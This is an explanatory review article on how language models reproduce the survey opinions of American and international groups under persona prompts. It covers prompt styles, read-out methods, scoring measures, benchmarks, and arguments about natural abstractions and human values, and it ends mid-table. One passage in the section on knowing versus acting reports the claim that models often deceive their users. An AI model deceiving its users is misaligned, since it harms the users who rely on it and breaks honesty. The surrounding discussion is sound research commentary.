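# Language models' capacity to represent the values of different groups on request

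## Background: language models, group opinions and the claim that human values are one concept

Large language models are computer programs that learn from huge amounts of text and produce text in reply. They can answer a question from a viewpoint that the user names. For example, a user can ask for a Democrat's answer to a question about taxes or religion, and then for a Republican's. The same model gives different replies, which researchers can compare with what Democrats and Republicans say in real surveys. Pollsters and social scientists would like to use such replies as a cheap substitute for surveying people. People who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what humans want, are interested because the replies may reveal something about how a model stores human values.

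Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, put 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew Research Center survey to six language models. One of their prompts is an unfinished interview transcript. The interviewer asks about the participant's politics, the participant replies "I am a Democrat", the interviewer asks how they would describe their household's financial situation, and the model has to supply the next line. To represent another group, the experimenters changed only the participant's first reply. They collected 100 replies to each question for each group. In the three models trained only to predict text, the differences between groups were about 70 per cent as large as those among real respondents.

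A model's parameters, the billions of numbers that make up the model, were the same in the Democrat's interview and the Republican's. Only the opening of the transcript differed, so the parameters must contain enough information to produce either set of answers. They could contain a full set of values for every group, or something much more compact.

### From predicting text to answering for a group

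A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token in position $t$, and the bar means "given". Training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next in the training text. To generate text, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

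A prompt in *Survey Response Generation* (2025) shows the link with opinions. It fills a template with details of a respondent to the 2016 American National Election Studies: race, age, gender, state, party, ideology, churchgoing and how seeing the American flag makes them feel. It ends mid-sentence with "In the 2016 presidential election, I voted for". The model's answer is the probability it gives to each candidate's name. Churchgoing conservative Republicans usually finish that sentence differently from secular liberals, so a predictor that ignored the description would do worse. Training on prediction therefore pushes a model to use whatever a text reveals about its writer, without separate training about groups.

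A model with only this training is a base model. Developers usually train it further on example answers and ratings of its replies until it behaves as a helpful assistant. The result is a post-trained model, the kind used in chat products. A researcher can give a post-trained model an instruction, but a base model continues documents, so the researcher has to write a document whose likely continuation is the answer.

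According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), prediction teaches a model to simulate many different characters, and post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, when a post-trained model answers as a Republican, the Assistant is playing a Republican. Grief-Albert and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation of their own results. Measured by shared two-word sequences, their post-trained models' replies were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as the matching base models' replies. In all 21 comparisons, the distribution of the post-trained models' replies was also further from the real survey results than the base models' was. But the post-trained models generally did better when asked directly what percentage of a group would choose each option. The researchers acknowledge that post-training may instead simply reduce the variety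 of replies, without one character playing another.

A persona prompt is text placed before a question that tells the model whose view to give. Examples are the interview transcript, the voter's self-description and a plain "Answer as a Democrat would". A group is any set of people that a survey can identify by party, age or nationality, or by a combination of traits, such as Asian Hindus.

Real groups disagree among themselves, so a model has to reproduce a group's opinion distribution, the share of the group that chooses each answer. Researchers can calculate these shares for Democrats and Republicans on about 1,500 Pew questions using OpinionQA, the dataset behind *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026). Suppose 70 per cent of Democrats favour a certain tax. A model that answers "yes" every time it speaks for a Democrat gives the majority's view but leaves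 out the 30 per cent who don't favour the tax. A model's own opinion distribution is the share of its probability, or of its sampled replies, that lands on each option, and researchers score the model by comparing this distribution with the group's. A prompt can also request the distribution directly. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) includes one prompt that requests the opinion of a random member of a group and another that requests the spread of opinion across the whole group.

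Survey answers are only indirect evidence about values. The question on household finances is mostly about the respondent's circumstances. A question about what the government owes the poor is more directly about values, but the answer also depends on what the respondent believes welfare programmes achieve.

### The natural abstraction argument

Some alignment researchers hope that a model trained on prediction already contains the concept of human values that they need. John Wentworth argues for this in *Alignment By Default* (2020), beginning with the example of a simulation of every molecule in a few human bodies. The simulation would predict everything those people do, including whatever follows from their values, but nobody could open it up and find the values. An engineer who wants an AI to aim at human values has to be able to point to them inside the model, which Wentworth considers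 the hard part.

A simulation of every molecule in a forest has no obvious place for "tree" either. Yet in many neural networks that learned only by prediction, researchers can find a single neuron, or a direction in the activity of a few neurons, that responds to trees. Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction. Most of the detail in any object gets lost in noise before it can affect anything far away. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but only its angle of rotation affects the rest of the gearbox. A concept is a natural abstraction if it summarises all the information that matters far away, more or less wherever that is. Such summaries save a great deal of memory and computation, so very different learners should end up with the same ones.

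In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, Wentworth pointed to infants, who learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. They could not do that by searching through every possible way of sorting images, so they must already favour a small set of candidate concepts. He also described a theorem that where things interact only with their neighbours, information stays relevant over a long distance only if it survives each step almost perfectly. The theorem is about how worlds are structured, and his mathematics did not yet address which learners will pick up which concepts.

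"Human" seems to be as good an abstraction as "tree", and Wentworth expects values to be part of the information in the concept "human", roughly as branching patterns are part of the information in the concept "tree". In 2020 he put the chance that a broad class of predictive systems would develop a simple, locatable representation of human values at about 70 per cent.

The last step is later training on feedback from people. This feedback is always an imperfect stand-in for what they want, but a system that already contains a model of human values can score well by using that model directly. For this to work, the feedback has to be accurate enough to single out human values, but noisy enough that the system does not learn the quirks of the feedback process instead. Wentworth doubted that a level of noise meeting both conditions had to exist. He put the chance of this step working at 10 to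 20 per cent if the system does contain the representation, and the chance of the whole path working at about 10 per cent.

A year later, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) split the general idea into separate claims: that the world allows compact summaries, that people's everyday concepts are those summaries, and that many kinds of learner converge on them. These concepts are the inputs to human values, which are things humans care about, such as trees, cars and other people. This is a weaker claim than one about the values themselves, because two voters can share the concepts of tax and poverty and still rank two budgets in opposite order. Wentworth has since called the claim about values the more uncertain one.

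Others have gone further than he did. In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026), the researcher known as davidad argues that leading models have grasped a natural abstraction of goodness itself, not just a reflection of human opinion. The other speaker replies that neither humans nor models have found one. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) takes a middle position, that learners with similar data and pressures do converge, but their agreement may be fragile. For example, standard image classifiers label an apple much as people do, until a barely visible change to the pixels makes them label it a toaster. According to *Abstractions are not Natural*, convergence comes almost entirely from similarities between the learners. Whichever view is right, training on human writing puts strong pressure on language models to learn human concepts, but the people who produced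 that writing disagree with one another.

### Whose values, and knowing them versus acting on them

The argument depends on there being one concept to find. In the comments on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth argued that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, meaning that none is arbitrarily close to another, so even a rough indication is enough to identify one. Critics dispute whether there are few enough of them for that to help. One commenter on the same post doubted that "justice" is a natural abstraction in the way "tree" is, because human ideas of justice depend on social instincts with a long and accidental history.

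Suppose a model has one value concept for Democrats, another for Republicans and others for the Japanese or for retired widows. Feedback might then fit several of them fairly well, and which one the system acts on could depend on who happened to give the ratings. Developers could also choose a concept deliberately. Either way, someone decides, openly or not, whose values the system acts on, and a better understanding of the model's internals would not make that decision for them. Even choosing "human preferences in general" is contestable. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue from humanity's moral record that aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one, and they find no obvious substitute.

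A model can also know what a group values without acting on those values, just as a historian can explain what a medieval monk would have thought of lending at interest without sharing his view. A model may predict Republican survey answers very well while the Assistant follows quite different priorities when it drafts a budget or runs software. In Wentworth's argument, a model learns about values through prediction, and only later training could turn that knowledge into a goal. Davidad is confident that models have grasped goodness, but he agrees in *Dialogue* that they still often deceive their users. Persona prompts test what a model can represent on request, not what it will do when nobody has named a group.

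### Four accounts of what a model might store

On the single-concept account, a model stores one concept of human values, and group differences are minor variations on it. If asked how a Democrat or a Republican would view a tax on the rich, the model would start from the same concerns about fairness and hardship in both cases, and a small adjustment for party would determine the answer.

On the separate-concepts account, each group has its own value concept. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) compares information of this kind to a phone book, in which every entry can be correct although the arrangement doesn't show who resembles whom. The Democrats' entry on the tax would not help in working out the Republicans' entry, and a new group would need a new entry.

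Robbani contrasts the phone book with a map, which fits the shared-dimensions account. On this account, the model stores a few dimensions on which values differ, perhaps one for economic equality and one for religious tradition, and gives each group a position on them. It could place a churchgoing Democrat using those two dimensions without storing "churchgoing Democrats" as a type. Representing the 169 combinations of attributes in Robbani's study would take 169 value concepts on the separate-concepts account, but only a handful of dimensions and a position for each combination on this one.

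According to the shared-evaluator account, a model reaches verdicts through a single mechanism that marks things as good or bad depending on the active persona. The mechanism might mark the tax as good under a Democratic persona and bad under a Republican one. This is compatible with shared dimensions, since a group's position on a few scales could determine how the mechanism marks the tax.

Any of the four could produce different answers for the Democrat and the Republican, so a difference alone is not enough to show which of the four produced them.

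## How a request for a group's view becomes an answer, and how the answer is scored

To compare a model with real groups, researchers describe a group in a prompt, turn the model's output into percentages, and measure how far those percentages are from a survey's. Researchers can do each step in several reasonable ways, and their choices can make the same model look well informed or worse than guesswork.

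### Conditioning on a background

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, treated GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, as a source of conditional probabilities. Let $B$ be a person's background and $V$ their vote. Given a description of the background, the model supplies $P(V\mid B)$, the probability of each vote. The result for a whole population also depends on $P(B)$, how common each background is:

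$$P(V)=\sum_B P(V\mid B)\,P(B)$$

If the prompt mentions no background, the model in effect uses the mix of people who wrote its training text, and people who write on the internet are not a representative sample of voters. Suppose 70 per cent of young people and 30 per cent of older people support a candidate. If young people wrote 80 per cent of the training text, the model would put the candidate's support at 62 per cent. In a country with equal numbers of young and old voters, the right figure is 50 per cent.

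Argyle and colleagues replaced the skewed mix with the backgrounds of real respondents to national surveys, mainly the American National Election Studies. They turned each background into a short first-person text, which might begin "Ideologically, I describe myself as conservative", and GPT-3 answered once for each respondent. They called the result a silicon sample. Its mix of backgrounds is as representative as the survey's, but this does not correct $P(V\mid B)$. If the model is wrong about how older churchgoers vote, it will still be wrong when the sample includes the right number of them.

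A prompt that says only "Answer as a Democrat would" leaves more to the model. Democrats differ in age, income and religion, and their opinion as a group is an average over all of them:

$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{Democrat})=\sum_b P(\text{answer}\mid b,\text{Democrat})\,P(b\mid\text{Democrat})$$

In a silicon sample, the mix of backgrounds among Democrats comes from a survey. With the short prompt, the model can only get that mix from its training. If young city-dwellers wrote most of the Democratic text in the training data, the model's typical Democrat may sound like a young city-dweller.

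### Three ways to name the group

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built the OpinionQA dataset and tried three styles of persona prompt. One of their questions is how much the ease of legally obtaining guns contributes to gun violence. The options run from "A great deal" to "Not at all", with a further option to refuse. To get a Democrat's answer, they put one of these in front of the question:

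- **An earlier survey answer.** The prompt shows Pew's multiple-choice question about party, with "Democrat" already selected.
- **A short biography.** The prompt contains a self-description: "In politics today, I consider myself a Democrat."
- **An instruction to portray someone.** The prompt tells the model to answer as if it considered itself a Democrat.

The survey answer and the biography suit base models, and the instruction suits post-trained ones.

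To measure steerability, Santurkar and colleagues ran all three prompts on every question, kept the one that brought the model closest to the group's real answers, and averaged the results. This method favors the model, because someone using a model in place of a survey would have no real answers to compare with and so could not tell which prompt to keep.

### Three ways to read the answer

The most direct method is to look at the probabilities the model assigns to the first token of its answer. The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the program records the logarithm of the probability of each option's letter. In an example from Santurkar and colleagues, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 answered the gun question as a Democrat and gave −0.6 for A, −0.8 for B, −13.4 for C and −14.8 for D. These correspond to probabilities of about 0.55 for A, 0.45 for B and roughly one in a million for each of the others.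 The researchers set refusals aside and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. By this method, 55 per cent of Democrats would choose "A great deal", 45 per cent "A fair amount", and practically nobody anything else.

Another method is to ask the same question many times and count the replies. If each reply is a single letter drawn from the model's unaltered probabilities, each letter's share of the replies will approach its next-token probability as the number of replies grows. The shares can differ from those probabilities if the model writes a justification before it chooses. A variant is to request 30 answers in one reply, where each letter can depend on the letters before it.

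A researcher can also ask the model what percentage of Democrats would choose each answer. The model then reports on Democrats from the outside rather than speaking as one. It might have learned the figures from news stories about polls. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?*, a 2026 study of simulated surveys, cites a related argument by Doudkin that a match between a model's results and published survey totals cannot show whether the model simulated respondents or estimated the population directly.

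Next-token probabilities are not always available. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) tried to read them from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra with reasoning switched on. None of the valid answers were among the 20 most likely tokens that OpenAI's service returned, so the researchers had to rely on sampled replies.

### Scoring an answer against a group

The options in most opinion questions have an order. If everyone in a group answers "A great deal", a model that predicts "A fair amount" for everyone is wrong, but less wrong than one that predicts "Not at all". A measure that only checks whether the percentages match for each option would treat the two errors as equal.

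Santurkar and colleagues therefore used the Wasserstein distance (WD), which measures how much work it would take to turn one distribution into the other. Moving the whole group by one option costs 1, and moving half the group by one option costs 0.5. For ordered options there is a simple formula. Let $F(k)$ be the share of answers that fall on the first $k$ of the $N$ options. Then

$$\mathrm{WD}=\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\left|F_{\text{model}}(k)-F_{\text{group}}(k)\right|$$

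The largest possible distance is $N-1$, when everyone in the group picks the option at one end and the model puts everything on the other end. The alignment score divides by this maximum, subtracts the result from 1 and averages over the set of questions $Q$:

$$A=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{WD}_q}{N_q-1}\right)$$

A perfect match scores 1, and the worst possible mismatch scores 0.

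For example, a group might split 40/30/20/10 on a question with four options, while a model predicts 20/30/30/20. The running totals are 40, 70 and 90 per cent for the group, and 20, 50 and 80 per cent for the model. The gaps are 20, 20 and 10 points, which add up to a WD of 0.5. Dividing this by 3 and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score of 0.83.

That sounds respectable, but other predictions for the same group put it in perspective:

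| Prediction | A | B | C | D | WD | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Equal shares for every option | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Everyone gives the group's most common answer | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| The average of all the other groups | 35% | 30% | 22% | 13% | 0.13 | 0.96 |

The model does no better than a prediction that gives every answer an equal share, which requires no knowledge of the question or the group. A prediction that everyone in the group chooses its actual favourite answer does worse than both.

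The last row is a group-blind baseline, a prediction that ignores which group the question is about. It scores 0.96 because groups within a country usually have a lot in common, so the average of the other groups is close to the right answer. A high score therefore doesn't necessarily show any knowledge of the group. A model has to beat the baseline to show that knowledge, and here the model's error is almost four times as large as the baseline's.

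In real comparisons, predicting the same answer for every group can score as well as a language model. Da Silva and colleagues compared several models with the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values, on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust. They divided respondents from five countries into up to 687 groups by traits such as age, sex and education. Predicting the average over all the groups for each one scored between 0.848 and 0.915, depending on the question. This prediction matched or beat the models in 157 of 164 combinations of model version, question and read-out.

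This baseline is demanding because it uses the survey's real average, which the models did not have. A model could correctly place retired people above the unemployed and still lose to the baseline because it overestimated everyone's happiness. So da Silva and colleagues also checked whether pairs of groups that are far apart in the survey are also far apart in the model's answers. On their scale, 1 means that the model ranks the distances between groups exactly as the survey does, and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.06, so in most cases the models reproduced little of the pattern of differences between groups, even when errors in the overall average are set aside.

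Other studies use different baselines. *SimBench* (2025) compares models with a baseline that gives every option an equal share, which is usually much easier to beat than the survey average. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, used four models to predict individual respondents' answers in two surveys. One baseline was a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same demographic traits. Unlike a group-blind guess, the table uses group information, so a model that beats it has added something beyond the usual answer for those traits. None of the models beat the table on either survey.

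### How the read-out changes the verdict

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared read-outs on five models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-4. It used questions from OpinionQA, from international surveys, and from a new set about which books people would like to read. The measure was total variation, the share of answers that would have to change for two distributions to match. A lower score is better, and the order of the options doesn't affect it. In the worked example above, the model's total variation is 0.20.

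GPT-4's average error was 0.550 when measured from its next-token probabilities. Assigning equal shares to every option gave an error of 0.363, so by this measure GPT-4 did worse than a guess made with no information. Its error fell to 0.278 when it wrote out 30 answers in a row and to 0.229 when it stated the percentages. Some of the error in the 30 answers is due to chance, since even 30 draws from the true distribution would be off by 0.115 on average.

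One explanation for the poor result is that GPT-4 put nearly all its probability on one or two options, as text-davinci-003 did on the gun question. Flattening the probabilities without changing their ranking reduced its error to 0.273. The same correction barely helped Meta's Llama 3 70B, whose error fell from 0.495 to 0.469.

Meister and colleagues also tested a model on odds stated in the prompt, so errors could not come from not knowing them. They told the model that a coin was biased, gave the exact chance of heads, and asked for a flip. The next-token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the stated odds. The results were much closer when the model wrote a sequence of 30 flips or stated the percentages.

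Meister and colleagues also paid people to estimate how groups would answer the OpinionQA and book questions. People's average error was 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated percentages. The researchers did not find GPT-4's lower error very encouraging, because people are known to judge the other party's views poorly, and nobody would base a social science survey on such guesses. These results are for models from 2024, but later studies have found the same gap between read-outs.

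*Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults. Combining five ideologies, two genders and two racial categories gave 20 groups, for a total of 1,680 question-group pairs. For each pair, the researchers asked the model 20 times for the answer of one random group member, with a one-sentence justification, and also asked it for the group's whole distribution of answers in a single request. Measured by Wasserstein distance, the distribution from the single request was closer to the survey's than the one built from the 20 answers in 77.3 per cent of cases.

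The main reason was that, for many pairs, all 20 simulated individuals gave the same answer. This was an advantage only where the real group was nearly unanimous, because the stated percentages tended to exaggerate disagreement there. GPT-4o-mini's training data could have included summaries of the survey results, which came out several months before the data's cutoff. The researchers thought these summaries were unlikely to include breakdowns for the 20 groups.

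Stated percentages are usually more accurate, but they may not describe how the model behaves when it plays a member of the group. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) tested how well three open models represented 66 countries and regions on the World Values Survey. Stated percentages had alignment scores of 0.843 to 0.875, compared with 0.765 to 0.804 for next-token probabilities. But the two methods gave different most common answers on 37 per cent of questions. A model could report that most people in a country would choose B, then choose A when asked to answer as one of them.

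Liu and colleagues found that neither stated percentages nor next-token probabilities were clearly better when they looked only at how close each method's top answer was to the survey's. The stated percentages did better at matching how spread out the survey answers were. On a scale from 0 (everyone gives the same answer) to 1 (an even split), the survey answers averaged 0.77. The stated percentages were slightly too even, at 0.83 to 0.87, and the next-token probabilities were far too concentrated, at 0.17 to 0.51.

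A model that tends to give even splits can score high by accident. When the prompt named no country, OLMo-3.1-32B's stated percentages matched Mongolia second best among the countries and regions, although the model was trained on almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers happened to be spread almost evenly over the options. When Liu and colleagues mixed the two read-outs, so that the top answer usually agreed with the model's own choice, Mongolia fell to tenth.

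These comparisons mostly involve post-trained models, whose replies varied less than base models' in Grief-Albert and colleagues' interviews. The read-outs also test different aspects of what a model stores. Accurate stated percentages show that it has information about a group, perhaps as remembered facts about polls. Next-token probabilities and sampled answers show how much that information affects its responses when it is prompted to answer as a member of that group.

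### How the wording changes the result

In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested wording more systematically, on five open models. They combined three ways of assigning the role with three ways of indicating the group. They assigned the role through a direct statement ("You are a Hispanic woman"), a description of someone else ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), or an interview in which the person had already answered questions about themselves. They indicated the group in ordinary words, with labelled categories such as "gender 'female'", or only with a title and surname, such as "Ms. Hernandez".

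The models wrote self-descriptions and social media profiles for 15 combinations of race or ethnicity and gender. Lutz and colleagues counted the words that set each group apart from a white or male reference group. Some of these words were stereotypes, such as "resilience" and "strength", which often appeared in descriptions of Black people. Names and the interview format reduced the number of such words in all five models. When the prompt used explicit labels, some models often switched out of English to describe Hispanic people. Names and the interview format mostly prevented this too.

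On 100 OpinionQA questions, for which survey data existed for only eight of the groups, wording made less difference. In the best model, OLMo-2-7B, the interview format reduced the average distance between the model's answers and the real ones from about 0.14 to 0.12, but only when it stated the group openly. The distance stayed at about 0.14 when the interview used names instead. Random answers had a distance of 0.25.

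Two much larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B, scored worse than random answers. Llama was good at identifying the majority's choice, but it gave one option a probability above 0.999 in 88 per cent of cases. This problem, also shown in the third row of the table above, comes from reading next-token probabilities, so the smaller model's better score is not evidence that it knew more about the groups.

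A prompt that works today may also stop working after a model update. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, proposed checks that need little or no survey data. One is that the same prompt should give similar answers after a minor update. Another is that a model's answer for the average person should fall between its answers for men and for women. If it doesn't, at least one of the three must be wrong.

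Researchers asked models to rate how harmful various claims would be to particular groups if the claims were false, and no model passed all the checks. Mistral-Large placed the average person outside the range on all four divisive topics. With the same prompt, simulated men's ratings of claims about abortion moved by 1.25 points between the June and November 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, while simulated women's ratings hardly changed. The gap between the two groups shrank from 2.09 points to 1.09.

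## How well models reproduce the views of American demographic and political groups

In early tests on American voters, Argyle and colleagues introduced the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how closely the links between ideas, attitudes and backgrounds in a model match those in real groups of people. They argued that GPT-3 contained many biases, both for and against the same groups, and that the description of a person at the start of a prompt selects among them. On this view, a model draws its text from many distributions, whereas most earlier discussions had treated a model's bias as one overall tilt.

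### GPT-3 and American voters

Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of people who had listed four words to describe each party's supporters in a survey, and had it produce its own lists. When given the background of a strong Republican, GPT-3 described Democrats as liberal, socialist, communist and atheist. When given the background of a strong Democrat, it described Republicans as ignorant, racist, misogynist and homophobic. The researchers then hired 2,873 people to judge the lists without telling them which ones GPT-3 had written. The judges thought a human had written 61.7 per cent of the human lists and 61.2 per cent of GPT-3's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

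The judges also guessed whether each list's writer was a Republican, a Democrat or an independent. This matters more than whether a list passes as human, because a crude caricature can do that too. They were right for 60.1 per cent of the human lists and 52.8 per cent of GPT-3's, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing.

Another experiment used silicon samples from the American National Election Studies. Each background listed up to ten details about a respondent, including party and ideology, and GPT-3 completed a sentence about the person's vote for president. The researchers counted a probability above 50 per cent for the Republican candidate as a Republican vote, and compared GPT-3's predictions with the votes respondents had reported. The table shows the correlations, using a measure for yes-or-no data in which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

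| Respondents | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Strong partisans | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weak partisans | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Pure independents | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.02 |

GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it could not have memorised anything about the 2020 result.

Much of this success probably comes from naming the person's party. Strong partisans nearly always vote for their own party's candidate, so a model needs little other information to predict their votes. GPT-3 matched the 2020 votes of pure independents, who lean towards neither party, only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Argyle and colleagues point out that independents are hard for anyone to predict, because they follow politics less and feel more torn between the candidates.

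The researchers also removed details from the 2016 backgrounds to see which ones mattered. GPT-3 could use either party or ideology to predict a vote, and party was more useful. With both removed, the other eight details together predicted votes better than any one of them alone, so GPT-3 did combine information such as race, age and churchgoing. But a model could do well on this test by doing little more than placing people on a left-right scale, so the vote result is weak evidence that GPT-3 had a separate distribution for every group.

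In *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026) studied the 2021 Czech parliamentary election by giving four OpenAI models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families the profiles of 3,880 survey respondents. The prompts included age, education, region, income, similar details and interest in politics, but not party or ideology. The best models' estimates of national vote shares were off by about 2.5 percentage points per party, similar to the error of good pre-election polls.

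However, when the researchers asked GPT-4.1 directly for the election result, its error was only 0.5 points, so a model could have got the national totals right from memory. The differences between profiles are more informative. Education and age consistently affected the predictions most, and predicted support for parties with similar voters tended to rise and fall together. Neruda and colleagues consider elections an unusually easy case because so many news articles cover who votes for whom.

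### OpinionQA: modest gains from naming a group

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions from 15 Pew polls on subjects such as science, health and personal relationships. The survey data let them compare the models' answers with those of 60 American groups.

The first test compared the models' opinions with those of 60 groups of Americans, using prompts that named no group. Every group's views were closer to those of the American public as a whole than any model's were. Base models tended to match moderates, lower-income people, and Protestants or Catholics. OpenAI's post-trained models were closer to liberal, wealthy and well-educated people.

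None of the models matched the views of people over 65, widowed people or frequent churchgoers well. Almost none of the workers whose ratings OpenAI used to train its early assistant models were over 65, which may partly explain the poor match with older people. There must be other causes too, because base models, which had no such training, also matched older people poorly.

The researchers then tried persona prompts for 22 groups on 500 especially divisive questions. All but one of the models generally moved closer to the views of the group in the prompt. But the gains were modest, even though the researchers kept the best of three prompts for each question. The gains were also about the same size for most groups, so the groups that a model had matched badly before were still matched less well than others.

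These results are compatible with GPT-3's success at predicting votes. American presidential voters mostly choose between two candidates, and a person's party often determines their choice. But members of the same party disagree on many Pew questions, and a model has to reproduce the full distribution of their answers.

Even giving a model a person's full political background doesn't guarantee accurate answers to other questions. The American National Election Studies also ask people to rate social and political groups on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) reused ratings that GPT-3.5 had produced from the demographic and political profiles of respondents in 2016 and 2020. When margins of error were calculated as if real people had given the ratings, the true average fell within the margin in only 3 per cent of tasks.

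### SimBench: a wider comparison

*SimBench* covers more models and a wider range of behaviour. It combines 20 datasets of survey answers, moral choices, economic decisions and other responses, and the researchers used it to test 45 models. The score compares a model's total variation (TV) from people's answers with that of the equal-shares baseline. The basic formula is

$$S=100\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{TV}(\text{people},\ \text{model})}{\mathrm{TV}(\text{people},\ \text{equal shares})}\right)$$

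A perfect prediction scores 100, and a model that does no better than assuming equal shares for every answer scores 0. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score, 40.80. The next highest among the leading developers' models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at 34.55 and DeepSeek-R1 at 34.52. Ten models scored below 0. American opinion surveys were among the easier tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67.2 when predicting the American public's answers on OpinionQA. The newest models in the comparison date from about spring 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the best models available now.

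A separate part of the benchmark asks for the answers of specific groups. The questions come from five large surveys, one of them American, and are ones on which groups differ a lot. Models scored lower when they had to predict the answers of one group instead of the whole population, by an average of 9.91 points for groups defined by how religious they are, 4.97 for political groups, 1.50 for age groups and 1.24 for men and women.

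Men and women give similar answers to most survey questions, so a model can do almost as well by predicting the overall average for both. The small fall for men and women therefore doesn't show that models can predict how the sexes differ. Religious and political groups are often further from the average, so a model has to predict the direction and size of the difference.

The researchers compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where most people agreed. The benefit shrank as disagreement increased, and the base models did better on the most evenly divided questions.

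The researchers attribute this to two opposing effects. Post-trained models follow instructions better, which added about 6.5 points on average, but their answers vary less, which subtracted about 1.7. Part of the difference could also come from how the researchers measured the answers, since they used next-token probabilities for base models and stated percentages for post-trained ones.

### What a persona adds to a model's answers

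Several studies from 2026 tested the effect of a persona by giving the same model the same question with and without the persona. They used open models, most of them small.

*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) uses American respondents' answers to 31 World Values Survey questions, for a total of more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs. The personas given to the models included up to eight traits, such as age, education, income, religion and ethnicity, but not party or ideology. The table shows how often each model chose the same answer as the respondent.

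| Model | No persona | Persona | Random guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-13B | 37.0% | 36.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39.1% | 39.8% | 27.3% |

Personas produced no clear overall gain or loss in accuracy for either model. Accuracy for low-income respondents rose by 1.9 points for Llama and 1.6 for Qwen, but Llama's accuracy for white respondents fell slightly. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and Qwen3-4B is very small, so newer, larger models might make better use of the same traits. The test also scores predictions about individuals. People with the same eight traits often disagree, so even a model that predicted every group's opinion distribution perfectly would get many individual answers wrong.

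Describing a person in more detail does not necessarily help a model predict their views. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) asked five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters how a person with certain traits would rate a text. The tasks, such as rating how toxic a comment was or how polite an email was, tested judgements of texts rather than answers to opinion surveys. The researchers tried every combination of the traits in each dataset.

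For toxicity, four of the five models agreed best with the human raters when the prompt included one to three traits. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Mistral-7B rose from 0.276 with no traits to 0.323 when the prompt included sexual or gender minority status and political affiliation. The prompt with all eight traits never produced the highest agreement. For politeness, four of the five models did best with no traits, and adding race lowered Llama-3.2-3B's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252.

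This method favours prompt lengths that allow more combinations of traits. Eight traits make 28 possible pairs but only one full set, and the best of 28 results will tend to look good by chance. Chance alone would not put the best results at one to three traits, though, because there are 70 ways to choose four, more than for any other number.

### When a persona makes the answers worse

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, including 11 base models and their post-trained versions. The models rated texts for offensiveness, politeness and intimacy. The study compared each model's distribution of ratings with that of human raters from the group in the prompt, using the same 0-to-1 alignment score as OpinionQA.

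Naming the group improved the scores of 10 of the 11 base models. Among the 12 post-trained models, it raised the scores of five, lowered those of five and made no difference to two. Its average effect on post-trained models also differed greatly between groups. When the prompt asked for a Black person's rating of an offensive comment, these models' alignment with Black raters was 0.074 lower than when the prompt named no group.

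The table shows why, using ratings of offensiveness from 0 to 1. The "real difference" is how far a group's average rating was from the average for all raters, and the other columns show how much naming the group changed the models' ratings.

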